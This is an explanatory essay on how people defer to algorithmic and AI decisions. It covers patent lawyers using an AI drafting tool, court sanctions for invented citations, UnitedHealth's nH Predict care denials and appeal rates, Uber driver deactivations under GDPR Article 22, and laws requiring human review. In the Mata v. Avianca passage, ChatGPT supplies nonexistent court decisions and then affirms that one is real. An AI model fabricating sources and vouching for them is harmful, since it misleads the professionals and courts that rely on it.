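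In an experiment on a legal task, Nielsen (2025) found that people were considerably more efficient when AI highlighted the relevant text, but AI summaries made no difference. Giving people both worked less well than highlighting alone. For contract review, this favours a tool that marks the words "fees paid" in the original clause over one that summarises the liability cap as a year's fees. A lawyer who reads the marked clause can notice what the summary leaves out.

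*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an early study that randomly gave law students access to GPT-4, found that it made their legal work much faster but improved its quality only slightly and inconsistently.

### The experiment with 133 patent lawyers

A newer experiment, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and tested what they could do once the AI tool was gone. Patent lawyers write the claims that define what an invention's owner can stop others from copying, so a careless word can give away protection.

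The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers InFlow, an unreleased writing tool from Google, and left 43 without it. Jeonghwan Park (2026) explains in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean, that InFlow could rewrite selected passages, give feedback in a chat and check a document against rules the user had set. The last function resembles a playbook. Lawyers at a separate firm marked the test work without knowing who had used AI.

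| Test | Who could use AI | Difference between lawyers with and without InFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Draft part of a patent, after 10 days | The InFlow group | 0.34 standard deviations better |
| Draft part of a patent, after 90 days | The InFlow group | 0.38 standard deviations better |
| Correct a flawed draft, after 90 days: lawyers with at least 7 years' experience | Nobody | 0.45 standard deviations better |
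| Correct a flawed draft, after 90 days: less experienced lawyers | Nobody | No average difference |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The gain of 0.34 standard deviations would move a typical lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of 100.

The test without AI is the most relevant to escalation because the lawyers had to correct a draft full of errors and list its strengths and weaknesses, much as a senior lawyer does when a junior passes work up. Three months with the tool seem to have made experienced lawyers better at this. Less experienced lawyers gained more from AI when drafting, but on average were no better at reviewing afterwards. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told Lichtenberg (2026) that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (*The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

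The sample is too small to support so strong a conclusion. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that only 91 lawyers finished the final test. Only 24 of them were juniors, seven of whom had worked without InFlow. With groups of 17 and seven, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' gain, or a loss of the same size. By the same calculation, the margin for seniors is about 0.5, so their gain is uncertain too, although adjusting for differences between firms could narrow both margins.

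Autor (2025) registered a plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, that would have given better evidence than the final study. The plan allowed for up to 350 participants and had them review drafts at the start and again after three months. The final study tested reviewing only at the end, so it could not measure how much each lawyer had improved.

Google employed Autor's six co-authors, provided the tool and paid the direct costs. The participating firms also draft patents for Google. Blind marking limits how much these interests could have affected the scores.

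Other experiments give mixed results for beginners. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers in the GPT-4 trial, describes a later trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better in a later part, even without AI. But *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help averaged about 50% in a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without it.

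The difference may lie in how people use the tool. Riva and colleagues propose, as an idea still to be tested, that people who are learning should attempt a task before they see the AI's answer. A legal department could ask junior lawyers to mark the clauses they would escalate before showing them the tool's flags. This would take longer, but it would give juniors practice in recognising exceptions that the playbook doesn't mention. Some of them will need that skill in ten years, when they handle the difficult cases the tool escalates.

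### Court sanctions for invented citations

Lawyers sometimes follow AI without independently checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it gave him court decisions that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed a document citing the decisions without reading them. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

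This was a clear case of deference, because Schwartz and LoDuca had complete authority over what they filed and a professional duty to check it. A banker who must explain a refused loan, by contrast, may have no power to change it. The two lawyers could have looked up the cases in minutes. LoDuca also signed the filing, but this didn't add a second check because he trusted Schwartz, who had trusted ChatGPT.

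Many similar cases have followed. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin already listed more than 500 decisions, from several countries, about court filings with material that AI had invented. Many of the filings came from people who represented themselves, and some courts only gave a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. It also can't show how often lawyers defer to AI, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and were correct, or how many errors went unnoticed.

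Courts have responded mainly by enforcing duties that lawyers already had. The judge in *Mata* wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. The US patent office also relies on existing duties in its 2024 guidance, which Nordqvist summarises, so a lawyer who uses AI must still check that what they submit is accurate.

An invented case is also unusually easy to catch, because the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look it up. A bad liability cap is harder to catch because the other party benefits from it. The warehouse company will not point out the words "fees paid", so the shop may not discover what it accepted until after the fire.

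## Health insurers' length-of-stay predictions and patients' appeals

A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home finds out within days and has a legal right to appeal. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used software called nH Predict since July 2019 to estimate how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Although nH Predict is a prediction tool rather than a chat assistant, it is a useful case because insurers must report many of their denials and appeals to the US government, so it is possible to count how often patients appeal and how often they win.

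The patients are enrolled in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide government-funded cover to people over 65 or disabled. About 33 million people were enrolled in 2024.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Most public knowledge of how the tool worked in practice comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman wrote in 2023 for STAT, a health news site. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints them. The tool belonged to naviHealth, which manages post-hospital care for several insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* from Becker's.

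Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. For decades, some homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible, so insurers had a real problem to solve. Most patients would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection.

A naviHealth case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems into the software, and answers questions about the patient's daily life, such as how much trouble they have eating with a spoon and how much help they need to get to the toilet. The software finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long they will stay and when they should leave. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney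 disease and diabetes, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

This figure describes how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some patients leave because they can't pay. If the database includes many such patients, the software will treat their short stays as normal.

naviHealth has not published any study of the tool's accuracy. Even a study of recent stays could mislead, because an insurer that stops paying on the predicted day causes many patients to leave around then, and the prediction will look correct.

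### The 1% target

In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days predicted. In 2023 it reduced this to less than 1%, according to internal documents that STAT obtained. The company applied the target to each case manager's patients as a group. Suppose a case manager has ten patients who are each predicted to stay 17 days, for a total of 170 days. The 2023 target allows about 171.7 days. If one patient develops pneumonia and needs ten more days, the other nine stays must be more than eight days shorter in total to meet the target. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon went back to hospital, so their short stays could offset someone else's long one.

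Former case managers said they risked discipline if they missed the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. naviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors only looked into the reasons when case managers missed it, and that it did not apply to any individual patient's care. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence about discipline is weaker because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

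Several former employees thought the tool was helpful for understanding what a patient would need, but they objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

### The physician who signs the denial

Case managers could recommend ending payment, but only a physician employed by naviHealth could issue the denial. Lynch told angry families that she was just a messenger, like the banker who had to explain a refused loan.

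The company says that physicians, not nH Predict, decide on coverage by applying Medicare's criteria. It says the tool helps families and nursing homes plan for the patient's return home. *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a KFF Health News article, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the predictions "are estimates only".

This could be true even if the prediction had a large influence, because naviHealth told case managers to time their reviews around the predicted date. A physician who reviews the case on day 17 has to decide whether the patient still needs skilled care. Without the prediction, that review might not have happened until day 30. An early review does no harm if the physician reads the records and approves more days when the patient needs them, and it may spare other patients an unnecessary stay.

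The dispute is therefore mostly about how carefully physicians reviewed the cases. In 2021, naviHealth staff complained that physicians had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its physicians to read everything.

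One case contradicts the claim that predictions play no part in coverage decisions. Frances Walter, aged 85, had a shattered shoulder and could not dress herself. A naviHealth physician cited the tool's predicted stay of 16.6 days when arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This happened in 2019, at an insurer other than UnitedHealth and before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so it doesn't show what UnitedHealth's physicians did later.

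Escalation could also work against patients. Until November 2023, naviHealth's front-line clinicians could not approve skilled care for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to a physician, who almost always refused, according to one current and one former employee. The company disputed this and said it didn't know its denial rates. It said it had sent the requests to physicians because they were complicated, and had dropped the rule when a review found that front-line staff could handle more of them.

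### Winning an appeal and getting another denial

When an insurer decides to stop paying, the patient can file a fast appeal with an outside contractor that settles such disputes for Medicare. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, fast appeals against ending rehabilitation rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, while enrolment grew by much less.

A successful appeal may gain the patient only a few days. A former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so naviHealth could start another review. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis.

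naviHealth said that it might issue another denial because something had changed, such as a family installing a wheelchair ramp, or because it disagreed with the contractor. A new review is reasonable when a patient has recovered further. But repeated denials reduce the value of even a fair appeal system. Suppose a patient needs four more weeks, the insurer issues a denial every week, and the patient has an 80% chance of winning each appeal. If the results are independent, the chance of winning all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

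Patients who lose their appeals can take the case to a judge, but this takes months. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and the tool predicted that she would need 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, when staff still needed a hoist to move her. She lost two appeals and stayed for nearly three months, at a cost of almost $40,000, before a judge ordered full payment. A family that could not risk that much would probably have had to take her home.

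### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care.

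UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that Lokken had these fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that the insurer did not pay for his care after the denial. It denies nearly all the allegations about how the company makes decisions.

The complaint alleges that when patients appealed these denials, about 90% were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. As Potter explains, the often-quoted "90% error rate" is this alleged reversal rate. No court has accepted either figure.

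The 0.2% figure looks much too low. If patients had appealed only 0.2% of decisions to end rehabilitation, the 227,000 fast appeals in 2022 would imply more than 113 million such decisions that year, or nearly four for every member of Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth's patients might have appealed less often than others, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but he allowed two claims about the insurance contract to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke this promise by using AI. UnitedHealth can easily show that physicians had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, since only they could deny care. To show that the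 prediction had real authority, the plaintiffs will have to show that it determined the decisions in practice.

In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how the tool works, how much money the company expected to save on this care, and whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care, but it may withhold the tool's source code, data and rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what managers wanted from the tool without being able to test how well it predicts.

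The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the tool may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and approval rules, which could have raised denials even without the tool's predictions. The court did not decide whether the tool made coverage decisions.

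In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add another defence, which *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) identifies as the filed-rate defence. This defence generally stops courts from awarding damages that would change a price filed with a regulator. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected members. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to do so and set the trial for December 2027 at the earliest. The court has since given the plaintiffs an extra month for expert evidence, so the later dates may also move.

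### What happens to 1,000 denials

The best published figures cover prior authorisation, in which a doctor or hospital must get the insurer's approval before providing a service. KFF, an American health policy research group, analyses the data insurers send to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

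Traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for only a few services, and its latest comparable appeal figures are from 2022. These are the results for every 1,000 denials:

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 115 | 64 |
| Reversed, at least in part | 93 | 18 |
| Upheld | 22 | 46 |
| Never appealed | 885 | 936 |

In Medicare Advantage, nobody challenged 885 of the 1,000 denials. The gap in reversals between the two programmes shows that a reversal rate of about 80% is not normal for every kind of medical appeal. It does not prove that private insurers make worse decisions, because the programmes cover different services.

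The figures cover everything from scans to chemotherapy and leave out decisions to end a stay the insurer has already approved, so they do not measure nH Predict's effect.

UnitedHealth and Elevance each denied about 13 requests per 100 members, although their denial rates were the highest and lowest among the large insurers that KFF compares. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests but received only 1.0 per member, while Elevance denied 4.2% and received 3.0 per member. Elevance may have required approval for many more routine services, which it then nearly always approved.

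### Why 81% is not the error rate

Appealed denials may differ from the rest, so we can't conclude from them that insurers were wrong in about 81% of all denials. People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and a hospital with limited staff will choose the appeals it expects to win.

Two very different situations could produce the same published figures. For simplicity, suppose that every appeal reaches the right answer.

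| Out of 1,000 denials | Patients with strong cases appeal more | Everyone is equally likely to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 300 | 807 |
| Wrong denials appealed | 93 (31%) | 93 (11.5%) |
| Correct denials | 700 | 193 |
| Correct denials appealed | 22 (3%) | 22 (11.5%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |

The insurer is wrong 30% of the time in the first situation and 81% of the time in the second. If we know nothing about the 885 denials that nobody appealed, the error rate could be anywhere from 9% (if all of them were correct) to 98% (if all were wrong).

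The first situation is more plausible, but patients also differ in their ability to appeal. Millam's daughter made about 100 phone calls after the insurer stopped paying. An equally ill patient with just as good a case but no family to help might have given up. If AI tools that draft appeals make appealing easier, more of the 885 denials will be reconsidered.

Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked a document, in which case the original refusal may have been reasonable. Conversely, Millam lost twice before a judge found in her favour.

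A random sample of denials avoids relying on appealed cases, which may not be typical. The inspector general of the US health department examined 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded in 2019, so the reversal rate was a very poor guide to the error rate among all denials.

But even a 13% error rate, or 130 wrong denials in every 1,000, leaves many patients without care they were entitled to. In 2019 patients appealed about 75 of every 1,000 denials and won slightly more than 60 of those appeals. So even if every successful appeal corrected a wrong denial, more than half of the wrong denials stood.

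### Rules that require an individual decision

Since January 2024, Medicare has required private insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. They cannot rely on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances, and they can use their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to predict the length of a stay, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

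Part of this duty dates back to at least 1987, when a federal judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing-home patients had a right to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that Medicare could not use unauthorised blanket rules to deny claims.

A similar California law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025 and applies to health insurers that the state regulates. An AI tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about a group. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary.

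SB 1120 probably would not help a Californian in Lokken's position, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a state-law case about how UnitedHealthcare marketed its plans on this ground, as Hilton (2026) reports in *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*.

Requiring a physician to decide is useful only if the physician has time to examine the case. According to Potter, a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its doctors used software to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor would have approved those denials, but nobody could have read the records at that speed. A regulator would need to check how long physicians spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, because the patient receives the same denial letter whether or not a physician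 examined the case.

The Medicare rules do not appear to have reduced denials overall so far. Insurers denied 6.4% of prior authorisation requests in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the first year under the rules, and more than 80% of appeals succeeded in both years. The published figures do not separate services, so the rules may have helped nursing-home patients while insurers denied more requests for other services. naviHealth gave its front-line staff more discretion two months before the rules took effect, but said that government scrutiny was not the reason.

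Better data may come soon. Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect prior authorisation figures for each service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The government has also been testing AI and similar tools itself since January 2026, for prior authorisation of selected services in traditional Medicare in six states.

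## Dismissed drivers and the legal right to human review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much people were involved in Uber's decisions to close the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for fraud. Critics of health insurers raise a similar question about the physicians who, insurers say, make every decision to refuse care.

### What the software flagged and what staff did

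Drivers backed by a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), brought three linked cases in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Two were against Uber and one was against Ola, another ride-hailing company.

One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers who had lost their accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, these employees had to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Uber told all four drivers that they had committed fraud and that its decision was final. Only one of the four messages explained what the driver had supposedly done.

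In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's explanation. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that two employees had to agree before Uber closed a driver's account, and that the judges considered this meaningful human involvement.

The Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the employees had done. They worked in Kraków, and TaxiPoint reports that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court saw no sign that they had contacted three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

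The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really taken part in the decision. An interview gives the driver a chance to mention information that the software could not have had, though it does not prove that the interviewer had an open mind.

Uber could have helped its case by showing how often its staff rejected the software's flags. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom are honest. If staff confirm 990 of the flags, at least 90 honest drivers lose their accounts, regardless of the protocols. If only five of the 1,000 are honest, the same 990 confirmations could result from careful work. A court would therefore need both the rejection rate and an independent check of some of the confirmed cases.

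### Article 22 and meaningful involvement

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing the account through which a driver earns a living clearly has such an effect.

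A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, as Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* explains.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, summarises the guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The banker who could only pass on a loan refusal would fail this test. A recruiter who is free to reject a tool's ranking has the necessary authority,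 but would fail if they approved every ranking without looking.

Under this test, Article 22 does not apply if an employee plays a real part in the decision, so the person affected cannot use it to contest the decision. The Court of Appeal also limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The driver whom Uber had interviewed therefore had a weaker claim to an explanation than the three it had never spoken to. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

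### What the drivers won

The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers the personal data behind the decisions and enough information to understand the reasons, including the factors the company had considered and roughly how much weight it gave each. Uber argued that revealing its methods would help fraudsters and competitors. The court accepted that trade secrets deserve some protection, but not that they justified withholding everything.

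The drivers could use this information to challenge their dismissals, but the order did not restore their accounts. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Personnel Today reports that the judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

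In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data protection authority, the fine concerns two practices in which no person took part. Uber temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

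The Amsterdam court had examined the final closure of accounts, but a driver stops earning as soon as a suspension begins. A careful review after a three-week suspension can restore the account, but not the lost income unless the company also pays compensation.

The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

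### When a score is itself a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

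The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the agency could say it only supplied a number, the lender could say it knew nothing about the calculation, and the applicant would get no explanation from either.

The ruling brings the law closer to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority, because it takes into account who effectively determines the result. But it doesn't define how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to apply. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores very probably draws strongly on them. It is much less clear whether the ruling covers advice that people often reject, as the professionals in the European Commission's experiment did.

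In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a second case, in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must show it to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see.

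The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their personal data would have changed the result. An applicant might learn, for example, that the company would have accepted them if they had earned €300 more a month.

These rights may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land notes that the new text would let a company fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch authority didn't know that they already had the right to ask for human intervention.

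### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets more detailed rules for people who work through apps such as Uber, Bolt and Deliveroo. It applies to about 43 million people, and its main rules on algorithms also protect those who are genuinely self-employed.

Suppose a delivery app's software suspects a courier of fraud. Under the directive:

1. A person must decide whether to suspend or close the courier's account.
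2. The platform must give the courier written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
3. The courier can discuss the reasons with a contact person who has the training and authority to do this job.
4. The courier can ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.
5. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it promptly, or pay compensation if it no longer can.

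The right to an explanation covers decisions that an automated system only supported, so it closes the legal gap that made the interviewed Uber driver's claim the weakest.

Under the directive, the people who supervise the software must also have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A similar rule would have given some protection to naviHealth case managers whose patients stayed longer than predicted, although an employer can still discourage overrides by giving staff too little time to investigate.

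Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. This could reveal a pattern that no single courier can see, such as software that flags people who work in areas with poor phone reception. But the directive does not require a different person to review a decision about an individual courier, so the employee who closed the courier's account could also review the closure.

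EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. The Czech government plans to bring the main rules into force on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

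The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late to implement the directive. In the meantime, a courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce it against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR.

### Four other laws

The European Union, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado have also passed wider rules that cover people outside platform work.

| | EU AI Act, Article 86 | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | California's automated-decision rules | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
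|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Lawmakers agreed to delay the main high-risk duties to December 2027 | In force since February 2026 | Firms already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027 | Replaces the state's 2024 AI law from 1 January 2027 |
| Who may appeal? | Nobody, but people may ask for an explanation | People subject to a significant, solely automated decision | People subject to such a decision, if the firm chooses to offer appeals | People refused a job, loan or similar benefit, if software materially influenced the decision |
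| To whom? | No appeal; the organisation using the AI explains | The organisation responsible for the decision | A human reviewer at the firm | A human reviewer at the firm |
| By when? | No fixed deadline | No special deadline for appeals | The firm replies within 45 days, or 90 if it needs longer | The firm explains within 30 days; no fixed deadline for the review |
| Must the reviewer be able to reverse the decision? | No reviewer | The Act does not say so, but the regulator expects it | Yes | Yes, but firms owe a review only where it is commercially reasonable |

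Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision. The right was due to apply from August 2026. The chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems has been delayed, but Article 86 itself has not, so it is debatable whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

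The British law lets companies make automated decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three exceptions, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. In return, companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Neither these rules nor the GDPR's apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

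California normally requires a firm to let people opt out of automated decisions about jobs, pay, loans, housing, education and health care. Under the human-appeal exception, the firm can refuse the opt-out if it lets them appeal to someone who knows how to interpret the software's output, considers the evidence they submit, and has the authority to change the decision. These requirements are much more demanding than those AB 1609 sets for customer-service agents.

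The hotel applicant whose CV no recruiter read might still have no right to appeal in California. A separate exception lets firms use software in hiring without offering an opt-out or an appeal if they use it only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

Colorado's 2024 law would have let people appeal harmful AI decisions and required human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. The new version requires human review where commercially reasonable, which gives firms more room to refuse. A lender might argue that reviewing a disputed £500 loan would cost more than the loan earns, although firms are most likely to automate small decisions like this one.

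None of the four laws provides an outside appeal like the one Medicare patients have. Regulators can investigate a firm that breaks the rules, but the first person to reconsider a decision works for the organisation that made it.

### Does human review work?

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people need a right to challenge automated decisions, including those of private companies. Those affected know facts that the software lacks, so their objections can correct errors. A hearing also treats them as people with something to say, and a firm that expects challenges has a reason to make decisions it can defend.

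Kaminski and Urban argue that such a right would be practical even at a large company, though critics often say otherwise. They note that American law already requires private firms to handle disputes in large numbers. A credit-card customer can dispute a wrong charge in writing within 60 days of the bill. The card company must investigate within a fixed time and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Article 22 gives a right to contest but sets out no comparable procedure. An equivalent rule might let drivers keep working during the review unless they posed a danger to passengers.

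Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, is much less confident about human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. Several of the experiments with recruiters support this view. The policies can then make matters worse, because a government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it. That person also takes the blame when something goes wrong, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

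Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification and the evidence before the agency adopts the system. By this standard, Uber's risk team would have needed test results as well as a protocol.

One reply is that supervising software and hearing an appeal are different tasks. An employee who checks hundreds of outputs a day has mostly the same information as the software and little reason to doubt any one of them. A reviewer on appeal knows that someone objects, and may learn from the driver that a faulty phone caused the activity that looked like fraud. The reviewer loses this advantage by reading only the original file or trusting the same tool.

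In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that adding a person to an automated process often fails, but they blame laws that never specify what the person is for. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time, information and authority, while treating a grieving customer kindly takes different skills. On this view, lawmakers should regulate the person and the software together.

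There is also some evidence that reviews change results. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. This suggests that appeals are worth having, but also that the software often suspended people wrongly. As with health insurance, we cannot tell from the survey how many of the others had a good case and gave up.

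Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that accuracy alone will not make people accept an AI system's authority. They also want understandable reasons and a credible second look, with impartial review and an effective remedy. Abiri uses "legitimacy" for people's belief that someone exercises power rightfully. But people can believe this of a procedure that almost never changes anything, which is Green's worry.

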